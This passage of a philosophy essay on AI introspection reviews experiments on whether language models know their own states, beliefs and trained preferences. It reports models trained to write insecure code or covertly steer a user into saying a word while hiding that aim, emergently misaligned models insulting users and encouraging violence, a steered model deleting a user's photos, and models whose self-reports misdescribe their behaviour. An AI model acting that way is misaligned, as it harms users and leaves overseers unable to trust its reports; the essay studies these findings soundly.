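Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's result more clearly, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but they also described many of the obsessive prompts as injections. This may have been reasonable, since a prompt to think constantly about sushi does introduce a thought, and the models had no better answer available.

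Singh and colleagues therefore ran another version that offered "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. In one wording, Llama 3.1 70B identified 40 per cent of the injections but called 38 per cent prompt manipulations. It recognised only 28 per cent of the obsessive prompts, and in 55 per cent of those trials it said that nothing had happened. The other models didn't reliably distinguish injections from obsessive prompts either.

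The comparison may be flawed because Singh and colleagues used the layer at which each model detected injections best, which was usually among the first ten, while Opus 4.1 did best about two-thirds of the way through its layers. A change in the first few layers is closer to a change in the words the model reads, so the model may find it harder to distinguish from a prompt. Singh and colleagues also couldn't test the Claude models, because only Anthropic can inject anything into them.

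Failing to tell an injection from a prompt doesn't show that a model has no inner sense. A woman may know that she feels dizzy without knowing whether the cause is wine or a fever. Singh and colleagues accept this, and add that passing their test wouldn't prove that a model has an inner sense either. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large. Its reports would be accurate, but it wouldn't represent the model's states as states of the model.

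### How a model comes to say "yes"

To find out what produces these reports, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced the process mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They worked with features, which are recurring patterns that researchers can pick out in a model's activations. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. When nobody has injected anything, certain features late in the network push the model towards answering "no". Macar and colleagues call these gates.
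2. An injection activates many features in earlier layers, each sensitive to a particular kind of change. These are the evidence carriers.
3. The evidence carriers suppress the gates.
4. With less pushing it towards "no", the model can report an injected thought.

When Macar and colleagues reset the gates to their normal activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. But if they started the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, it still named the right concept 46 per cent of the time, down from 58 per cent. So the mechanism for noticing an injection can fail while the injected state and much of the model's ability to name it survive. An inner-sense account predicts this pattern, though the mechanism detects a disturbance, not a belief.

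Human raters don't see a model's activations, so they can't directly reward accurate reports about them. But in OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model with published versions from each stage of training, the ability to make such reports first appeared when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The pairs didn't have to be about introspection, since training on any one subject produced the ability to some extent. Training the model only to imitate good answers did not produce it.

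Other parts of training may hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. In Lederman and Mahowald's trials, the large models often leaned much more strongly towards "yes" in their middle layers than they did without an injection, even when they then answered "no". A model that denies noticing anything may therefore have the information and lack only the tendency to report it.

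### Guessing your own temperature

Comșa and Shanahan dismissed Gemini's story about reading its poem aloud, but they accepted another of its self-reports as introspective. They asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and then say whether its temperature setting was high or low, and it answered correctly. A model has no direct access to this setting, but the temperature had affected the sentence and the sentence had affected the answer, which met their definition of introspection.

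Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this makes introspection too easy. Suppose someone takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake. You can now say correctly whether you have a fever, but you haven't introspected, because anyone could read the same thermometer.

They repeated the test with four models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models had to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*), and the instructions asked for a factual sentence, a crazy one or didn't specify. The models nearly always said that their temperature was high after a crazy sentence, whatever it really was, and low after a factual one. They were no better at judging their own temperature than other models that were shown the same sentence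 and told the instructions.

Song and colleagues propose a stricter definition. A system introspects if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because engineers can read every activation of a model they control, just as Unit 7's engineers can read its store. Without the limit, a model could never have an advantage over them. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) more simply compares the model with an observer who sees only its input and output text.

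By either standard, the models didn't introspect on their temperature. But temperature only affects how the sampling procedure picks words using probabilities the network has already computed. The network's only evidence of the setting is the words already sampled, so its failure isn't surprising. The experiment is a good argument for the stricter definition but tells us little about whether models know what they believe.

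In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova uses an idea of Shoemaker's to raise a further problem. If you feel a pain, you may wonder what is causing it, but you can't wonder whether it is yours. A model that judges its temperature from a sentence can be wrong about whose temperature it is judging, because somebody else may have written the sentence. Lindsey's planted "bread" suggests that judging from activations doesn't prevent this mistake either, since Opus 4.1 could come to claim a word it hadn't chosen.

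Aoki and colleagues tested whether models could control states that an observer couldn't infer from the text. They had four models repeat the same sentence for 50 turns, and after each turn gave them a score calculated from their activations. The models had to raise the score without knowing what it measured. There were small effects in a few settings, but no model raised the score reliably. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the evidence on privileged access as mixed.

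### Paris or New York?

None of these experiments is about belief. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. The researchers chose questions that a model could answer correctly and added a false claim, such as "According to Encyclopedia Britannica, the capital of France is New York." The model then reasoned in writing before answering.

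The researchers wanted to know how strongly Paris and New York each figured in the model's reasoning. They took its activations from each step and layer and inserted them, one at a time, into a separate run of the same model. In that run the model had to continue the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", with the activation in place of the "x". If it went on to talk about Paris, the activation counted towards Paris:

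dominance of Paris = activations that produced "Paris" / all activations tested

In Gemma 3 27B, the typical gap between the true answer's dominance and the false one's was 0.45 without a false claim. It fell to −0.22 when the false claim came from an anonymous Reddit post, and to −0.40 when it came from an encyclopaedia. In Llama 3.3 70B, the gap stayed positive in both cases. When Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues strengthened the answer a model hadn't chosen, the probabilities shifted towards it in 67 to 85 per cent of cases.

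To test whether the models could track these states, the researchers sorted the dominance scores into low, middle and high. They showed a model 30 prompts labelled 1, 2 or 3 and asked it to label others, without telling it what the numbers meant. The models were right more often than the one-third expected from guessing.

Singh and colleagues tested whether a good score required access to the model's states. They trained a simple classifier on only the model's initial representations of two words, such as "France" and "New York", before any layer had processed them in context. The table compares the classifier with the model, in per cent correct.

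| | The model itself | Classifier with two words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, dominance of the true answer | 46 | 50 |
| Llama, dominance of the false answer | 54 | 55 |
| Gemma, dominance of the true answer | 48 | 57 |
| Gemma, dominance of the false answer | 42 | 50 |

These figures show that one can predict the scores this well from the words alone. Singh and colleagues suspect a simple explanation, such as common names tending to have higher scores. The classifier had hundreds of examples to learn from and the models had 30, so the comparison doesn't show which is the better judge.

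Two further results support Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. Where the two models' scores differed, each model predicted its own scores better than the other's. And when they injected the false answer into Gemma's activations, the share of prompts for which it predicted a high score for that answer rose from 17 to 47 per cent, while an unrelated injection made little difference. Singh and colleagues reply to the second result that a model could be estimating the score from the two words, and that an injection would disturb its representation of one of them. The first result is harder to explain away, but a model might predict its own scores better just because it reacts to the question as it did before, much like the models that predicted their own answers by simulating themselves.

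Another test looked for signs that Llama uses information about conflict between the two answers. When the prompt told it to trust the user, it accepted the false claim in 39 per cent of low-conflict cases and 53 per cent of high-conflict ones. When the prompt told it to trust itself, the figures were 11 and 7 per cent. These results are consistent with Llama detecting the conflict and following the instruction more closely. But even if Llama doesn't detect the conflict, the instruction could have more effect when the two answers are closely balanced.

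My main doubt is whether the experiment is about belief in the sense used so far. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues say that a "belief" in their sense need not be something the model takes to be true. A woman who reads that New York is the capital of France may think about New York while rejecting the claim, and her brain activity would presumably reflect that thought. The models also never had to say what they believed, only to give a number for something that nobody had explained to them. Doing this well would be more like noticing a tune in one's head than knowing one's own opinion.

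### A state that guides choices but goes unreported

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a state that affects a model's behavior much more strongly. Earlier researchers had found a direction in the activations of open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other feelings. Ferrara added this direction to the activations of three small or medium-sized models, including Qwen2.5 32B, while they worked on neutral tasks, and then asked them what had changed.

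Qwen2.5 32B never named pain in 2,880 trials. But when it could choose between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials with the pain direction, compared with 16 to 29 per cent with the sadness direction. The state was still present when the model answered, since a classifier could tell pain from sadness almost perfectly from the activations at that point. Keeping the direction active while the models answered made little difference at the dose earlier researchers had used, and the models still named pain in at most 1.9 per cent of trials.

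Schwitzgebel expected a real nervous system to develop a shortcut from pain to reports of it. Ferrara produced such a shortcut by training. After practice on 80 tasks, the models with 7 and 8 billion weights reported the state correctly in every new task. Ferrara kept the text the same in every training condition, so the models could learn the right answer only from their activations. This precaution matters because, according to *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model to give the right report without relying on the state it describes.

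"Pain" may not be the right name for the state. When Ferrara had models complete "I feel:", the pain direction made them write words like "guilty" and "worthless", and none of the 160 completions mentioned physical pain. A model might reasonably not call this pain, but without extra training, Qwen2.5 32B didn't report any other change either.

### What would count against a constitutive account

Shoemaker could accept all of these failures, because constitutive accounts are about the beliefs of rational thinkers, and an injected activation need not be such a belief. "Bread" is neither true nor false, so nobody can believe it, and a model that doesn't notice the concept in its activations hasn't overlooked a belief. A pain isn't a belief either. Even if researchers injected the whole thought that Lyon is the capital of France, it might not be a belief, since it might not combine with what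 the model knows about embassies and parliaments, give way to contrary evidence, or last after the injection stopped.

The successes don't refute him either. He denies that people learn of their beliefs through an inner detector, but he can accept that they detect other internal states, such as dizziness. The successes do help defenders of inner sense a little, because they show that a network can develop a separate mechanism for detecting some of its own states without anyone designing it. This seems to slightly weaken the argument that evolution wouldn't have produced an inner sense.

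A better test would start with a belief that a model uses well but sincerely denies having. Suppose developers use training, rather than injection, to make a model take Lyon to be the capital of France. It names Lyon when asked for the capital, plans visits to the parliament by way of Lyon, infers that the embassies are there, and changes its mind if someone shows it an atlas. But when asked whether it believes that Lyon is the capital, it says no. It also bets that it lacks this belief, and warns users not to expect it to send them to Lyon. It readily reports its other beliefs and is good at working out what other people believe, so it has the concept of belief and isn't reciting a line about machines having no beliefs.

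The model would have to say that Lyon is the capital of France when asked directly. If it said "Paris" but kept sending people to Lyon, Coliva could compare it to Jane, who sincerely calls her husband faithful but searches his pockets, and attribute the travel advice to a mere disposition.

Such a model may be hard to find, because any model that uses the ascent routine will say that it believes whatever it takes to be true. Researchers could try to make one by disabling some of a model's activations, as Macar and colleagues did with the gates. They would look for activations that affect the answer to "Do you believe that Lyon is the capital?" but not the answers to "Is Lyon the capital?" or "Does Anna believe that Lyon is the capital?" They would also have to check the model's bets and plans, in case they had only made it unable to say "I believe".

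If every change that impaired the model's knowledge of its beliefs also impaired its reasoning about the world, that would support a constitutive account. Byrne could explain the result too, since on his account we use the same abilities to know our beliefs and to reason about the world. But if the damaged model reasoned as well as before about France and about Anna, and could find out what it believed only by rereading its own answers, Shoemaker would have to say whether it had lost its beliefs, its rationality or its concept of belief, and how anyone could tell.

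## A model trained to have preferences it was never told about

Training can change a model's preferences as well as its beliefs, without anyone telling the model about the change. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to have randomly chosen preferences, then asked the models to describe those preferences.

They set up 100 imaginary characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth always chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed in the same five respects, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, and the character preferred the option with the higher score:

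score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Each w is a weight, and each x is the option's value for that feature on a common scale. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 60 and floor area a weight of −100, and two flats differ only in these respects. A flat with values of 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.8 for floor area scores 54 − 80 = −26, and one with values of 0.3 and 0.2 scores 18 − 20 = −2, so Macbeth takes the smaller flat with the lower ceiling. Because the weights are random, such tastes are as likely as ordinary ones, and a model can't guess them from what people usually like.

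The training text consisted of 50 choices by each character and never mentioned the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and inferred the weights that best explained them. The inferred weights matched the intended ones well, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model. In separate conversations, where the models had no earlier choices to look back at, the researchers asked them to imagine making a choice as Macbeth and to report only how heavily they were weighing each feature.

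The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights that governed their choices.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses by the original models, before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
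| New characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

For the third row, the models practised on the correct weights of half the characters and then reported the weights of the other half. The last two rows concern characters whose choices were never part of the training, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. The highest correlation found in similar tests of people is about 0.8.

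A few months earlier, in *Tell me about yourself*, Jan Betley and colleagues had trained models to have broader tendencies, such as taking or avoiding risks. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the models could report these tendencies even though nothing in the conversation revealed them.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran three of Betley's tests on open models. They trained one model to prefer a gamble to a smaller but certain reward, another to write insecure software, and a third to play a game in which it had to get the other player to say a particular word without saying the word itself or revealing its aim. They then asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and "What word do you want the user to say?" The answers matched the training 100 per cent of the time for risk and 85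 per cent for insecure code. For the game, they matched 66 per cent of the time when the word was "ring" and 56 per cent when it was "spring".

If Shoemaker's argument covers preferences and goals as well as beliefs, a rational model should know its own preferences and goals, and we need to explain why GPT-4o's reports weren't more accurate. We instead need to explain why they were accurate at all if the argument covers only beliefs.

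### Asking for something you don't want

Shoemaker also applied his argument to desires and intentions, so George must be able to hide his ignorance of these too. He hid his ignorance of his beliefs by avoiding Moorean sentences. *Shoemaker, Lecture II* (2015), the MIT seminar handout on rationalism, lists four sentences that might be equivalents of Moorean sentences for other mental states, including "Please close the window, but I don't want you to."

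George could reason about this sentence much as he did about the rain. He is cold, and he can see that asking Anna to close the window will help. He also knows that people usually ask for what they want. If she asks whether he wants it closed, he will say yes.

But someone could sensibly say the sentence. A hostel warden who likes fresh air may still have to tell a guest, "Please close the window. I don't want you to, but the neighbours complain about the noise." A defender of Shoemaker could reply that the warden does want it closed, all things considered. "Want" does have this broad sense, which covers whatever a person chooses to bring about, and in that sense the sentence still sounds wrong. But George can answer questions about such wants by deciding what to do. He has no similar way to answer questions about wants in the narrower sense, in which the warden wants the window open.

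The second sentence, "Would that he would come, but I hope that he doesn't", expresses two opposed wishes. A woman might have both about her former husband coming to her birthday party. If she had said "He has gone out, but I believe he hasn't", she would have to take something back, whereas here she only has to admit that she is torn.

People can truthfully say one of the other two sentences, the one about going for a run. "I'll be there, but I don't intend to be there" sounds absurd only if "I'll be there" announces a decision. A defendant who plans to skip his trial but expects the police to bring him could say it as a prediction.

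These are all things people say, but the absurdity of Moorean sentences also affects silent belief. *Kinky desires* (2008), a working paper subtitled "Why there is no Moore's Paradox of Desire", therefore considers desires with Moorean content, such as wanting something to happen and also wanting not to want it. Suppose a novelist wants to win a prize but would like to be someone who doesn't care about prizes, so she wants to win without wanting to. Her wish can't come true while she still wants the prize, but she hasn't made a mistake, because wanting something doesn't involve taking it to be true.

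In another argument, about the will, Shoemaker asks us to imagine someone who seems to be carrying out a sensible plan and whose remarks mostly fit what he is doing, except that he keeps saying he has no idea what is going on. Shoemaker finds it hard to make sense of such a person. MIT's handout describes real cases that come close, including people who move the pointer on a Ouija board and patients with alien hand syndrome, whose hand seems to act outside their control. These cases don't amount to self-blindness, since the same people know what they are doing the rest of the time. A stronger objection in the handout is that we often do what anyone would do in our situation. If George finds himself at the stove with an egg in his hand, he can tell without introspecting that he is making breakfast.

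### Why "is it good?" doesn't tell you what you want

George could tell what he believed by asking what was true. The obvious counterpart for desire, asking whether a thing is good, can give the wrong answer. A man with depression may agree that seeing his friends would be good for him, and even think it the best way to spend the evening, without wanting to go.

In a passage Byrne discusses in *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, Richard Moran connects self-knowledge with making up one's mind. Webber (2016) objects that making up our minds can tell us what we desire only if we already have some other way of knowing our desires. The depressed man can decide whether an evening out is worth wanting, but to learn whether he now wants it, he has to find out whether his desires have followed his judgement.

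Byrne proposes a rule like the one he gives for belief: roughly, if doing something is a desirable option, believe that you want to do it. Someone who is offered a beer on a hot day thinks about the beer, not about herself, and concludes that she wants one. Unlike the rule for belief, this one can lead to a false conclusion. The depressed man can reason from "seeing my friends is desirable" to "I want to see them" when he doesn't want to.

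According to Baker's *Why Transparency Undermines Economy*, Lauren Ashwell argued in 2013 that Byrne's account of desire either fails or needs additions that remove its main attraction, its economy. The difficulty lies in what "desirable" means. If it means "good", the rule misleads the depressed man. If it means "appealing to me at the moment", the rule works much better, but he then has to know what appeals to him, which is much of what the account was supposed to explain.

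Unlike beliefs, desires can also conflict without either being mistaken. If George believes that Anna is at work and also believes that she isn't, one of his beliefs is false, and he ought to give one up. If he wants another glass of wine and also wants to drive home, he can't have both, but neither desire is an error. The argument about Moorean beliefs therefore loses a step when applied to desires. In that argument, someone who accepted a Moorean sentence ended up believing both that she had a belief and that she lacked it. A woman who says "I want him to come, and I want him to stay away" has two desires that can't both be satisfied, but her account of herself is consistent.

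People also disown some of their desires. A man who has given up smoking may regard his craving as something that happens to him, like hay fever. He usually knows about it because he feels it. If he discovered it only by noticing that he always walked home past the tobacconist, the discovery would be surprising, but it is hard to see why his earlier ignorance would have been irrational.

### Desires that a person stands behind

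The philosopher Akeel Bilgrami accepts that a constitutive account can't cover cravings like this. In *Self-Knowledge and Resentment* (2006), he restricts it to beliefs and desires held as commitments, a distinction Coliva also uses. On his view, someone committed to giving up smoking thinks she ought to live up to that commitment. If she accepts a cigarette at a party, she is prepared to criticise herself and try to do better next time. She couldn't be prepared to do this without being aware of her commitment, so the awareness is part of the commitment. She can have a mere disposition to reach for cigarettes without being prepared to do any of this, and she may not know that she has it.

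The restriction fits ordinary cases well because it puts a kind of self-awareness into the definition of a commitment, but this opens it to the same objection as Coliva's account. Even if Bilgrami is right, it isn't clear that his account covers any of the trained models.

Training gave the gambling model a strong tendency to choose the risky option. For this to be a commitment, the model would have to treat a cautious choice as a lapse, perhaps by apologising for it or taking care to avoid it next time. The training didn't require this, and the questions put to the model didn't test for it. The same model might be committed to giving people prudent financial advice, and might criticise its own gambles when someone pointed them out. It would then resemble Jane, who trusted her husband but searched his pockets. A constitutive account restricted to commitments would guarantee that the model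 knew about its commitment to prudent advice, but not that it knew about its tendency to gamble.

This limits how useful the account is to anyone worried about AI systems with bad goals. Developers want to know about tendencies that a system acts on but wouldn't endorse, and Bilgrami leaves these out.

Macbeth's preferences are even further from being the model's commitments. An actor who plays a miser doesn't have to care about money. Plunkett and colleagues describe the choices for the new characters as resting on the models' beliefs about, for instance, which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. GPT-4o may therefore have learned that Macbeth dislikes large flats, and used that belief both to choose for him and to answer questions about how it was choosing. That would be a kind of ascent routine, in which the model answers a question about its own preferences using a belief about somebody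 else's.

### One cause of two effects

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. They say that training on choices may also have happened to teach the models to report the weights accurately without introspection. Singh and colleagues say the model might retrieve a stored fact about its preferences without monitoring the process that produces its choices. They add that an outsider with enough of the model's choices could work out the weights, as the researchers did. The model therefore has privileged access only compared with someone who sees a single conversation.

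Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that if training causes a preference and separately causes a true report of it, the report doesn't depend on the preference. They quote Betley and colleagues, who had admitted that their models' behaviour and reports might be "two different effects of the same training data". Similarly, a parent could reward a child for sharing his toys and also teach him to say "I'm generous". The child would be right about himself, but he would keep saying it even if he stopped sharing.

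There is evidence that, for tendencies like a taste for risk, the behaviour and the self-description have a fairly simple common cause. Wang, Engels and colleagues found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) that this kind of training often amounts to adding the same vector to a model's activations whatever the input, which steers the model towards a general concept. A constant push towards risk would make a model choose gambles and answer "risk" when asked which it prefers. Bozoukov and colleagues trained such vectors directly for the insecure code and the word game, and got at least as many correct self-descriptions as before. A vector for risk had little effect on answers to questions about code, so the models hadn't acquired a general ability to describe themselves.

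*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. Such training can make a model harmful in unrelated ways, such as insulting people or encouraging violence. The researchers also asked the models whether they were good or evil, honest or dishonest, and so on. Across 15 models, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-rating was 0.79.

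But a model that gives nasty answers to everything may give a nasty answer about itself too, just as a man in a foul temper may call everyone an idiot, including himself, without noticing his temper. The results after a second round of training, on correct answers, are more revealing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trivia models' average harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43, while their self-ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The largest model had mostly recovered, but the two smaller ones still behaved much worse than their self-ratings suggested. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, because the harmfulness score counts only the worst of ten responses to each prompt. But they had roughly agreed before the second round, so that round evidently changed the smaller models' self-ratings more than their behavior.

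### Moving the report without the behaviour

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, deliberately separated the two effects. They measured how much risk four open models took in two games, one with cards and one with a balloon that can burst, and how the models described themselves in two questionnaires. They then added directions to the models' activations. Directions built from descriptions of thrill-seekers and similar people changed the self-descriptions in 31 of 40 tests and the behaviour in none of 40. Directions built from the models' own choices changed the behaviour in all 16 tests and had only weak, inconsistent effects on the self-descriptions.

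The researchers could combine one direction of each kind to make a model take more risks while describing itself as more cautious, or the reverse. Depending on the model, 69 to 89 per cent of the combinations designed to do this succeeded.

These results seem to conflict with Betley's, but the two studies may concern different things. A direction built from choices in one game kept only 7 per cent of its effect in the other. It may therefore have made the models turn over more cards without giving them a preference for risk, in which case a model that still called itself cautious wasn't wrong. The results for the descriptions are stronger evidence against self-knowledge, because a model that starts calling itself a thrill-seeker but plays exactly as before has described its play inaccurately.

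Training models on records of their own conduct doesn't solve the problem either. When Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models, the models learned to predict the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models used to behave. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a tendency such as giving in to pushback may not be represented in any single computation, because it exists only as a pattern across many conversations. If so, a model has nothing to base a quick self-report on. Macbeth's weights are easier to report in this respect, since each choice of a flat depends on all five.

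### The same choices, with and without accurate reports

The clearest evidence about the Macbeth case comes from a later study, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), which repeated the training with open models, whose weights and activations the researchers could examine. In the Qwen3 family, models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion weights, began to report its new preferences accurately. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion weights ended up negatively correlated with their choices. These models tended to say they favoured what they chose against, and nobody has explained why.

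The researchers then tracked a version of the largest model during training. After 1,000 steps, its choices matched the intended weights with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports matched its choices with a correlation of only 0.25. By step 3,000, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included reports. Large Gemma models didn't show this delay. In some training runs their choices and reports improved together, and in others the choices came to match the intended weights closely while the reports stayed inaccurate.

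To find what had changed inside the Qwen model, Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of training layer by layer. They found that the later version relied on information stored five or six layers earlier. They suggest that the machinery that puts things into words can use a preference only if the preference is stored early enough. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 14-billion-weight model that had reported its preferences badly. The model still chose well, and its reports became much more accurate. Training only the later layers never had this effect.

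They also compared the parts of the network that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting. On a measure where 1 means the two patterns are identical, models with accurate reports averaged 0.34 and models with inaccurate ones 0.08. The two groups overlapped, so the measure can't establish whether an individual model's reports are accurate. But the accurate models seem less like the child who learned to say "I'm generous", because their reports and choices seem to share a source.

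Shoemaker could accommodate both stages. Early in training, the preference guided the model's choices but wasn't available in his sense, because the model couldn't yet use it in answering questions, and later it became available. This is a fair description, but it makes the self-knowledge depend on where in the network the training happened to store the preference. An engineer's choice of which layers to train largely determines whether the 14-billion-weight model will know its preferences, and the model chooses sensibly for Macbeth either way. Reporting its preferences accurately looks like a skill the model learned and could easily have failed to learn. On a constitutive account, a rational agent's knowledge of its own commitments shouldn't depend on learning such a skill.

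All these reports were immediate answers. When Atkinson and colleagues let the 32-billion-weight model reason in writing first, its reports were fairly accurate throughout training, even when its immediate answers were poor. They tried this in only one training run and don't say how the model managed it. It may have tried out a few flats on Macbeth's behalf and noticed which it would pick, as Katherine imagined holding a newborn to find out whether she wanted another child. The written reasoning might show whether it did this. Giving the same prompts to a second model trained to have different preferences would show how much of the answer came from the model's own choices.
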